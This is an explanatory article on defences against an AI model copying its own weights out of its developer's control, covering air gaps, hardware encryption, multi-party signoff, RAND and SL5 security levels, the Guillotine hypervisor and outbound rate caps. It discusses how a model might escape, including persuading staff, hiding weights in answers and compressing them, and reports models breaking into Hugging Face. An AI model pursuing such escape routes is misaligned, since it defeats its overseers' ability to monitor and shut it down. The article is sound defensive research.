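# Air-gapped clusters, hardware encryption and multi-key signoff as defences against an AI stealing its own weights

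## What the three defences are meant to stop

Self-exfiltration happens when an AI model copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. A model that got its weights out could keep running where the developer cannot watch it or switch it off.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed three defences against this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. The proposal takes up only a few lines of the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*. Aschenbrenner expects that attempts to give AI systems the aims their developers intend will sometimes fail, and he wants developers to be able to keep such a failure from becoming a catastrophe. His first layer of defence is an airgapped cluster, a large group of computers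 with no network connection to the outside world. Beyond that he asks for much more extreme security, "from hardware encryption to many-key signoff". Hardware encryption keeps the weights scrambled everywhere except inside approved chips. Many-key signoff, or multi-party authorisation, is a technically enforced rule that an action needs the approval of two or more people. According to a footnote, its purpose is to guard against people whom the AI has fooled or persuaded into helping it. Aschenbrenner grants that none of this is foolproof against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work).

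A companion chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, gives much the same list as a defence against Chinese espionage. Its air gap covers the computers that serve a finished model as well as those that train it, and its signoff rule is broader, requiring several people to approve the running of "any code". So the three defences started out as measures against spies, and Aschenbrenner also applies them to an AI that already runs on the protected computers. The main dispute is how well they work against that AI.

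The proposal became less remote in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI later raised the number of compromised services to four. Security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the models with the strongest hacking skills, and that tests of such models may need a fully isolated environment. Sending commands to outside computers is different from moving weights there, though, and encrypting the weights does nothing to stop a model from sending commands. An air gap can help prevent both, which may be why Aschenbrenner puts it first. He wants it to stop a model from "doing damage in the real world" as well as from copying itself.

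### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Aschenbrenner describes an AI model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose report is the usual reference on securing weights, put the most advanced models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or a few hundred feature films. More recently, *So you think you can airgap?*, Conference Intel's summary of a talk by the Anthropic engineer Ziyad Edher, gave the weights of Anthropic's Claude models as "multi-terabyte".

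The file can't be used until somebody loads it onto accelerators, the specialised chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic. Whoever copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which is much larger than the cost of running the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

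Copying also leaves the original in place, and the developer cannot delete the copy from someone else's computer. Developers lose control in a similar way when they publish a model's weights on purpose. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with open weights, the safeguards are gone.

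Model weights have also leaked by accident. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked". The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. People leaked the weights both times. A copy that a model made of itself would be at least as hard to recover, and probably harder, because a developer can sue a person but not a model.

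### The four steps of self-exfiltration

Before a model can run somewhere else, something has to reach the weights, decrypt them, move them out, and find computers to run them on. A defence that reliably blocks any one of these steps is enough, but nobody should count on a single defence to do so, which is why it makes sense to have several.

**Reaching the weights.** A running model doesn't automatically have access to its weights, even though in some sense it *is* its weights. When a user sends a question, software turns the text into numbers, and the accelerators combine those numbers with the weights to produce one token. The cycle then repeats for the next token. The weights shape every answer but never appear in the text that the model receives. Similarly, people can't list the synapses in their own brains by introspection, even though all their thinking depends on them.

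To get at the file, a model would need some other program with permission to read it. Many models now write and run programs as part of their work, so the risk depends on whether the machine running those programs has any path to the weights, which developers can decide. RAND points out that most uses of a model need no flexible read access to the full weights, so developers can put a narrow interface between the file and everyone who uses it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the most heavily protected AI systems, keeps experiments run by AI models out of the Weight Enclaves, the separately isolated parts of the network that hold the weights. Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research on a model's inner workings do need direct access, so a model that helps with those jobs comes closest to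 its own file.

Of the three defences, multi-party authorisation helps most at this step. If opening the weights takes two people, neither an employee nor a model with an employee's password can do it from one account.

Hardware encryption keeps an AI from decrypting the weights it copies. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues call for, data arrives at the accelerator already encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. A program that copied the file from a disk or from the host computer's memory would get unreadable data. The key then needs protection, and because it is tiny compared with the weights, defences that rely on the size of the weights don't protect it.

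**Moving the weights out.** The air gap is meant to prevent this. Without a cable or radio link to the outside, there is no ordinary way to send out terabytes of data, and RAND expects the size of the weights to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Someone could still carry out a disk, which is again a matter for authorisation, or a clever adversary could improvise a channel across the gap.

To run stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, according to RAND. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Most of the developer's defences don't work on computers it doesn't control. Encryption is the exception, because if only approved chips can obtain the key, the file is useless on any others, however many the thief has.

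The signoff rule looks like the least technical of the three defences, and the other two seem to depend on it. An isolated cluster still needs new software and replacement parts, and people have to take its results out. Somebody also has to decide which chips get the key to the encrypted weights. An AI that can persuade the people in charge of these steps to approve what it wants doesn't need to defeat the isolation or the encryption, which is the situation Aschenbrenner's footnote describes.

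All three defences protect the file that holds the weights, but a model's abilities could spread in other ways. RAND's list of attacks on weights includes distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first from its answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can gather weights onto a few secured servers, while the techniques behind them sit in documents, code and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Based on RAND's figures, I think leaked techniques are the smaller worry for self-exfiltration, because someone who had only the techniques would have to pay for the training run again.

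### The thief outside and the model inside

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessed passwords and malicious USB devices to bribery and armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Nearly all of these methods assume that the attacker starts outside the defences.

A model trying to steal its own weights already runs inside the air gap, on the accelerators that hold its decrypted weights. Much of an air gap's usual value comes from keeping intruders and their commands out, which does little to stop a model that is already inside. Against this threat, the air gap matters only for keeping the weights from getting out.

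The AI also works at machine speed and in many copies. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of instances in one cluster, all running complex code. No team of people could read everything they write, and security procedures that assume an intruder will need weeks to learn the system would have to work much faster.

An AI also has easier access to staff than an outside attacker does. A foreign intelligence service that wants an employee's help has to find one, approach them, and bribe or threaten them, all at some risk of exposure. A model that works with the same employees talks to them all day, and making requests of them is a normal part of its job.

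The most awkward difference is that the model may help build the defences. Aschenbrenner recommends that once AI systems can do research and development on their own, their developers should "put them to work on further hardening security". Defenders will want the best engineers available, and by then those may well be AIs. But the three defences are meant to hold even if the model is untrustworthy, and in that case an untrustworthy model would have written part of the code that confines it. The recommendation makes sense only if a person or another system can check that code well enough to catch a flaw the model put there deliberately.

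The model also has some disadvantages compared with an outside thief. It has no body and no money of its own, so it needs a person to break into a building or tamper with a chip at the factory. The developer can record every word it produces, pause it or retrain it, which no company can do to a foreign spy agency. The model would also have to find computers to run on, which a thief already has. An accomplice could make up for most of these disadvantages. A state that wanted the weights and a model that wanted to leave, for example, could help each other a great deal. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is mainly about a trusted AI insider that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals, but it adds that outsiders may subvert AI systems too.

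*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human personnel. It starts from the definition of insider threat that the US National Insider Threat Task Force adopted in 2012: the threat that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Because this definition includes unwitting harm, a security team can treat a model as a possible insider without first settling whether the model has intentions.

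### RAND's five levels

How much security is enough depends on the attacker it has to stop. RAND's 2024 report, for which its researchers interviewed 32 experts, uses two matching scales. The first ranks attackers by skill and resources in five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5), each with all the abilities of the one below it. The second has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which describe what it takes to withstand each class. Aschenbrenner's three defences first appear at different security levels.

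| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND's benchmark adds, among the three defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Central management of all encryption keys |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, insiders | Multi-party authorisation for sensitive access |
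| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, where available |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Confidential computing means running a program inside hardware that hides its data from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. It extends encryption from weights on a disk to weights in use. This is the kind of hardware encryption that matters against a model, because a model's weights are in use whenever it runs. RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

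Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class, OC5, as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, spending years and up to $1 billion on one operation. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scales have nonetheless remained in use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to the protection of know-how in 2026.

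A model that tries to steal its own weights doesn't fit well into RAND's attacker categories. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. That seems right for a disgruntled employee, who has access but no special skill at breaking encryption. A highly capable model could have the employee's access and the skills of a state hacking team, so a developer that classified it as an insider and stopped at SL3 would be preparing for a less capable attacker.

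Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft aims at the top level, class misaligned or compromised models that may try to exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat". Their first version leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later revisions, but notes that the defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against a model. That is plausible for encryption and the air gap, because a missing network connection obstructs a spy and a model alike. It is less convincing for the people who control access, because background checks look for employees who might betray the company, and an honest employee whom a model had misled would pass them.

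## How an isolated cluster is built

An isolated cluster must still exchange some data with the outside to be useful. Engineers need to bring in training data and software updates, and people need to read the model's answers. Much of the design work therefore goes into deciding where the cluster's openings are and what may pass through them.

The draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) is a useful example because it covers a whole company's working network. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June (*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). Its 43 controls, or individual security requirements, are additions to SP 800-53, the general catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency. They began with whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and left most of the everyday controls for later versions. They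 wrote it mainly for an AI company that has nearly automated its own research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

### A guarded room inside an isolated network

Thiergart and colleagues call the outer layer the SL5 Network. The company develops, trains and uses its protected models on this network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, so staff in a San Francisco office could work with a data centre in another state over an encrypted line. The line would have at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

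A cluster spread across linked sites is less isolated than the term "air gap" suggests. The line between the sites runs through the outside world, and encryption is the main protection against outsiders reading its traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can protect such long lines against a capable state. A model trying to escape would gain less from the line than a spy would, because the line leads only to another protected site.

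The Weight Enclaves sit inside this network and contain the weights and the machines that work on them directly. Each enclave has one guarded link to the surrounding network, since code has to get in and answers have to get out. A hardware limit on outbound data makes this link too slow to carry the weights out in any useful time. Thiergart and colleagues call enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but it is probably more accurate to say that the air gap surrounds the company's whole network.

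Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network line may connect two enclaves directly. This is probably because a line fast enough to keep two enclaves synchronized would also be fast enough for someone to steal the weights from one of them. A company that wants the same model in two places has to send it on encrypted disks.

An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and signed. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make, and the chips in the enclave refuse any code that lacks it. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments there, where a researcher types a command and sees the result at once, because they would let unsigned code run. The ban matters for self-exfiltration in particular, because a model with access to one beside its own weights could write a program and run it before anybody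 had looked at it.

The rooms follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for places where staff handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous shell that blocks radio signals and muffles conversation. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so that a stranger cannot slip in behind an employee. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

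Certifying that a room meets these requirements is a weak spot. Government sites have government inspectors, but the draft gives the job to the company's own chief security officer or site manager, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that provides. They also let the building rules vary with the threat. A company may worry only about theft of its weights and keys, or about sabotage and "autonomy threats" as well. Self-exfiltration is both a theft of weights and an autonomy threat, so a company that planned only for human thieves could easily leave out a safeguard it needed.

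### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company wants its most capable model to plan an experiment on a new batch of text from the web. The text arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors search it for material that could corrupt or manipulate an AI, such as poisoned training examples or hidden instructions. They have to check everything a model might take in, including code, configuration files, images and sound. Anything that looks suspicious, or that the detectors can't classify, stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it, and the rest moves on. If there is too much quarantined data, the company may have people review only a sample. The company also records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can recheck the data with a better version later.

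Thiergart and colleagues write that the best screening measures available are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they require companies to pay for research into better ones. The staging area therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for an outsider to get a message to the model. If the operator keeps bringing web text across the air gap, an outside accomplice could perhaps use that text to send the model instructions.

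Next, the model needs software to run on. Engineers write it in the wider network, test it to a standard meant to withstand state attackers, and sign it before it enters the enclave. AI models may do part of the checking. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can craft inputs to fool models that review code. Their warning concerns outside attackers, but a company would have a similar problem if it used one copy of a model to review code from another copy.

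The model then runs inside the enclave and produces its plan. Before the plan leaves, software in the enclave can shorten it, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or combining many results into one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this to save capacity on the narrow outbound link. It also leaves less text in which a model could hide something. But the discarded reasoning is some of the best evidence of what the model was doing. Anyone who wants to monitor it has to do so inside the enclave, with software tested and signed in the same way as everything else there.

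Finally, the experiment has to be carried out. In one arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues describe, less capable models in the wider network turn the plan into code. That code can run without the full human review, in confined physical machines or virtual ones (simulated computers that run as programs on real ones) with few privileges. This exception is necessary because a company would lose most of what it gained by automating its research if it had to wait for a person to read every experiment.

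The exception may be the part of the arrangement most useful to a hostile model, though, even if it gets the model no closer to its weights. It lets code that the model designed run outside the enclave, on a network that also holds the company's research and, presumably, the tools engineers use to prepare software for the enclave. If that code broke out of its confined machine, the model could try to tamper with those tools. The Hugging Face break-in makes that a realistic worry. In the draft, the outer air gap and the limit on outbound data would still hold after such a breakout, which is a good argument for building them in hardware.

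### RAND's data centre for finished models

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a type of SL5 facility that "can be built today with proven technologies". The newer design attempts much less, which helps reconcile the two judgements. It covers only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Such a data centre has no training data to import and no experimental code to run, so its designers can close most of the openings that would have to be guarded under the SL5 draft.

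RAND's researchers split the system into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A common kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. Because the receiving end has no light source, neither a software fault nor an intruder can reverse the flow. A firewall filters traffic with software, so an attacker who takes over that software can change what it lets through.

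The protection a diode gives depends on which way it points. One that points into the data centre lets requests in and nothing out, so the weights can't leave along that path even if an attacker controls every computer inside. The answers have to leave by a separate path. An outward-pointing diode on that path stops anyone from sending commands back in through it, but it doesn't stop weights from being sent out in place of answers. To defend against self-exfiltration, the outward path also needs a check on what leaves or how fast it leaves.

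RAND also calls for formally verified protocols between the separate parts. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and formally verifying one means proving mathematically that its design follows its specification. Testing can miss a case that fails, whereas a proof covers every case in the specification, but nothing outside it. If the specification allows the model to send out text, a proof can establish that only text gets out without ruling out hidden information in that text. The proofs are practical only for small systems, so the designers keep features to a minimum. They apply the method at every level, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

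In their 2026 slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young start with the losses an operator has to prevent, then remove every process step and feature the work can do without. Their design is a data centre that tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software, has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and keeps hardly any staff on site. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose facility.

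That is a fair challenge to the SL5 draft, which adds controls to a general catalogue and is meant to let a research company keep its way of working. Comer and Young are probably right on security alone, since an attacker can't use a feature that the operator has left out. But AI companies make new models as well as running finished ones, and a facility with fixed software can't be used to make them. RAND accepts that the restrictions narrow the use of its design and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

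Operators of ordinary systems patch flaws as people discover them. In a facility that rarely changes its software, a flaw could remain for a long time, and a hostile model running there every day would have many chances to find it. Formal proofs reduce that danger for the parts they cover. However, RAND names a state as the adversary, and a design that keeps a state out does not necessarily account for a hostile program that starts inside.

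### Guillotine, a design for a hostile model

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from the case that Thiergart and colleagues leave to later versions, where the model itself is the attacker. It proposes a hypervisor, a program that runs other software on a machine and controls what that software can access. Cloud companies already use hypervisors to stop customers who share a computer from accessing each other's data.

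On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor and the software it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the shared circuits, so the software can learn about the hypervisor from small differences in timing. That is tolerable when the software belongs to an ordinary customer, but Mickens and colleagues fear that a capable model would use such traces to study its confinement and find a way out.

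In this design, the model and the hypervisor have separate cores and separate memory, and no wiring lets the model's cores reach the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores have full access to the model's side, so they can pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. They also lock the memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable code or rewrite existing code. Mickens and colleagues extend similar protection to the memory that holds the weights, so that programs on the model's cores can't read or alter them, which would block the first step of self-exfiltration.

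The model has no direct access to a network, a disk or even a GPU. It places each request in a small area of shared memory, and the hypervisor inspects the request, communicates with the device and puts the result back. The hypervisor can therefore log everything that goes in or out. When the hypervisor connects to other computers, it identifies itself as the host of a potentially dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to keep models from working together to improve themselves.

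In normal operation, the model may send and receive whatever the hypervisor allows. If something goes wrong, the operators can tighten the isolation in stages. They can restrict or log the model's traffic more heavily, cut it off from every device but leave it switched on so that they can examine it, or power everything down and unplug the cables. Two further stages are destructive. In one, the system damages its own cables so that somebody has to replace them before the model can run again. In the other, fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the whole installation.

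Seven administrators share control. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, in case the model has persuaded some of them to help it. The software can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console send each other regular signals, and if the signals stop, the system shuts down and disconnects.

Mickens and colleagues considered a hostile model more carefully than the other designers did, but their design, Guillotine, normally runs without an air gap. It stays connected until a detector or an administrator raises the alarm. The researchers assume that the detector is trustworthy, and they sketch several methods it might use but otherwise treat it as a black box. Late detection is still useful against some kinds of harm, because pulling the cables stops an attack that is under way, but it doesn't help once the weights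 have escaped. An operator whose main fear is self-exfiltration would do better to put Guillotine inside an air gap than to rely on its cut-offs.

The destructive stages also seem unlikely to be used. Three people would have to agree to burn or flood a very expensive installation, probably on incomplete evidence, when they could turn off the power instead. Destroying it would make sense mainly if they no longer trusted the power switch.

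Guillotine is a proposal from a 2025 research workshop and would need newly designed chips. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that it would make models more expensive to run, but don't estimate by how much. Much of the expense could come from the hypervisor's work on every exchange with a GPU, because GPUs do most of the computing. The researchers want governments to require the design for dangerous models and to reduce legal liability for companies that use it.

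| Design | Main adversary | Contact with the outside | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) | Top-priority state operations | None for the company's network; one narrow link between each enclave and that network | Interactive work on the weights, fast links between enclaves, public access |
| Secure inference data centre (RAND) | The most advanced states | Limited, through one-way links | Training, frequent software changes, general use |
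| Guillotine (Mickens and colleagues) | The model | Open until an alarm, under supervision | Ordinary processors and a lower running cost |

The designs can be combined. A company could run its enclaves on Guillotine-style chips and serve finished models from a facility like RAND's. It would then have to pay for all of them, and the costs are the main reason to doubt that companies will build any of these designs before they have to.

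### What isolation costs

The restrictions would affect researchers first. Much research on a model's inner workings is done in quick rounds of looking at a result, changing a line of code and trying again. In a Weight Enclave, every code change must be tested and signed, so a round that used to take a minute might take hours or days. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delays by allowing rapid experiments in the wider network, with models that need less protection. That helps with many questions, but not with those that only the most capable model can answer, which are often the interesting ones.

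Every point of access to the SL5 Network has to be inside a shielded area, so nobody can do this work from home or join a video call from the desk where they do it. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a forum post about giving outside auditors access to AI models, recommends shielded rooms of the same general type (a SCIF is the US government's version). It concedes that someone has to build and maintain the rooms and that auditors would find it more convenient to work at home, but argues, without a detailed calculation, that the rooms can easily be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies. It also mentions a less strict option, locked-down laptops that let a person see a screen and type but not copy files in bulk. A company might use those for less sensitive work, but they wouldn't satisfy the SL5 draft.

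*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a company's head of security, argues that tight security hurts productivity much more if a company waits until the need is urgent and then forces its engineers to use whatever is ready. One of its suggestions for air-gapped work is to experiment early with a new office for employees who like to work from home. The argument seems right, but a company that follows it takes on a definite burden now to guard against a danger it may not yet believe in.

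The amount of software is a further difficulty. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to make SL5 available to American companies. According to the essay, the code of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines. Nobody can check that much code to the standard an enclave requires. A company would have to pick out the small part that needs the weights, perhaps rewrite it, and keep the rest outside the enclave. RAND's researchers face the same problem and solve it by starting again with a minimal system, which is easier for them because they have no existing research operation to keep going.

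The most serious drawback may be that isolation hinders training across several sites. During ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after each step, typically every few seconds. Chips in different enclaves could not do this under the SL5 draft, because the outbound link is too narrow for the traffic and larger transfers have to go by disk. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Each site would train separately, and the company would exchange corrections once a day on physical media. At one step every ten seconds, each delivery would have to replace 8,640 exchanges. They acknowledge that this kind of training may prove infeasible and ask for other ideas.

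If none is found, a company that wants SL5 protection has to fit each training run into one facility, no matter how much power and how many chips the run needs. A rival without this restriction could spread a run over several sites and might finish a larger model sooner.

A public service takes requests from the internet and sends answers back, so its operator can't cut it off completely. The SL5 Network therefore has no publicly accessible parts, which Thiergart and colleagues can accept because they expect internal use to matter more. But a company that sells access to its best model needs a copy of the weights on machines that customers can reach, and a thief, or the model, will target the copy with the weakest protection. The air gap around the research network then protects only unreleased models. These may well be the most capable ones, so the protection is still worth having, but a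 model loses it on release unless the company also isolates the machines that serve customers.

RAND's design might suit some of these uses. A ministry that can wait for its answers could use a model behind one-way links. Those links would make it harder to serve consumers who expect a reply within seconds, or businesses whose programs call a model thousands of times an hour. An emergency service is a less obvious fit for an isolated facility than RAND's recommendation suggests, at least if the facility tolerates as much delay as the one in Comer and Young's slides.

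### How ready the industry is

The security measures that companies could introduce now fall well short of isolation. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. Its researchers think a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. Completing the list would make a company's weights much harder to steal, but the company would still be two levels below SL5, at which RAND calls for complete isolation.

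Both the SL3 controls and the SL5 draft adapt SP 800-53, which NIST wrote for information systems in general. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind SP 800-53 and similar standards fail in data centres that train frontier models. NIST has begun to address AI directly. At a July workshop (NIST, 2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 draft and RAND's Jair Aguirre presented the SL3 work. A separate NIST draft guideline describes the main threats to AI data centres and possible solutions. None of these documents is binding on companies.

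The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at frontier AI organisations don't reach SL5. The page is undated, but it gives the task force about 50 participants, while the March 2026 draft describes a technical group of 100, so the judgement is probably from 2025. It also comes from people whose project depends on the gap being real. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly does not expect data centres to be secure against advanced states on their current path.

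Developers have at least taken part in the planning. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but note that being listed does not imply agreement with the draft. According to *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's co-authors on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. These can show whether researchers can work under the rules, but not whether the defences would hold against the people or models they are meant to stop.

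The target date has moved only a little. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, spoke of giving American companies the option of SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. The 2026 draft aims for 2028 or 2029. The goal is still only an option, meaning that a company would have prepared enough to switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

That timing is tight by the draft's own account. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successor without help. If either is right, the main situation they wrote the standard for could arrive before the standard is usable. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this is likely on the present course.

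A company can write new access rules in weeks, but shielded rooms have to be planned before construction, and chips with the right security features take years to develop. IAPS notes that operators are building AI data centres faster than ever. Many of the sites that will hold the most capable models in 2028 are presumably already planned or under construction. Sites built without shielding and separate rooms will be hard to convert within six months.

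## Limiting how fast data can leave

The one link out of a Weight Enclave has to carry answers, so it could also carry the weights. An outbound rate cap, enforced in hardware, limits how many bits per second can leave over that link. The company has to set the cap low enough that sending out the weights would take far too long, but high enough that the answers still get through.

Limiting the data rate can work because weights are much larger than useful answers. A link capped at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), much slower than most home internet connections, can carry about 11 GB a day. That is roughly 3.6 million pages of plain text, more than any research staff could read. A 2 TB model would take half a year to send over the same link.

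A cap also works when nobody notices the theft. Guards and monitoring software have to recognise stolen data, and a capable model might disguise it. A cap applies to all outgoing data, so even perfectly disguised weights can leave no faster than the hardware allows. A model that had taken over every computer in the enclave still couldn't raise the limit. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail".

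### How long a theft would take

The time T, in seconds, that a thief needs to get the weights out is

T = 8S / (c f R)

S is the size of the weights in bytes, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The compression factor c is how many times smaller the thief can make the file, f is the share of the outflow that the thief controls, and R is the cap in bits per second.

A thief who can use the whole link (f = 1) needs about 4.4 hours to steal a 2 TB model at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), an ordinary speed for an office network. At 1 Mbit/s the theft takes 185 days, or 12 days if the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold.

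In practice f should be well below 1. A thief who used the whole link would crowd out the real answers, and people would notice. A careful thief has to hide the weights among legitimate traffic, which leaves room for only a little stolen data at a time.

| Share of the outflow (f) | 1 Gbit/s, uncompressed | 1 Gbit/s, sixteenfold compression | 1 Mbit/s, uncompressed | 1 Mbit/s, sixteenfold compression |
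|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 185 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 years | 116 days |
| 1% | 19 days | 28 hours | 51 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.5% | 37 days | 2.3 days | 101 years | 6.3 years |

A long T helps partly because it gives the defender more chances to catch the thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so the thief finishes with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is now in days. If p is 1%, a 185-day theft succeeds about 16% of the time and a 12-day theft about 89% of the time. The paper uses a p of only 0.1%, at which even the 185-day theft succeeds 83% of the time. So a cap that only stretches a theft to six months does little without decent monitoring. The model is crude, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores that a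 busier thief is easier to spot.

Slowing a theft also means the model is older by the time the thief has all of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having. This is a reasonable point about commercial theft, but it is weaker for self-exfiltration, because a model that is two years out of date could still do harm once nobody can switch it off.

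### How far the weights can shrink

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, with little loss at up to about fourfold compression, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief could compress the weights much further and repair the damage with more training after the theft.

They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The researchers call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score dropped to 48.4%. At 1.15 bits, an existing compression method they used for comparison did no better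 than guessing.

The method worked less well on a larger model, Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. At 3 bits per weight, their method did no better than the existing one.

The researchers also suggest that a thief might shrink Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, 160-fold. They measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't fully test what the compressed model could do. There is some reason to take the figure seriously, because larger models generally lost less accuracy in their weights, and the most capable models are far larger than any in the study. If 160-fold compression worked, the theft would take 28 hours instead of 185 days.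 Sixteenfold compression seems a fair assumption for an example, but a company setting a real cap on outgoing data should probably allow for more.

Damaged weights would be less useful to an escaping model than to a spy. Someone outside has to retrain the copy, using their own computers and training data, before it works properly. A state could do this easily, but a model without an accomplice would have to rely on the damaged copy to arrange it.

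To see the effect on T, Brown and colleagues consider a model about the size of GPT-4, with 3.6 TB of weights and 100 million daily users. The thief controls up to 200,000 of the accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what they receive. Using those upper limits, the estimates work out as follows:

| What the service sends its users | Uncompressed | Thirty-twofold compression |
|---|---|---|
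| Text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

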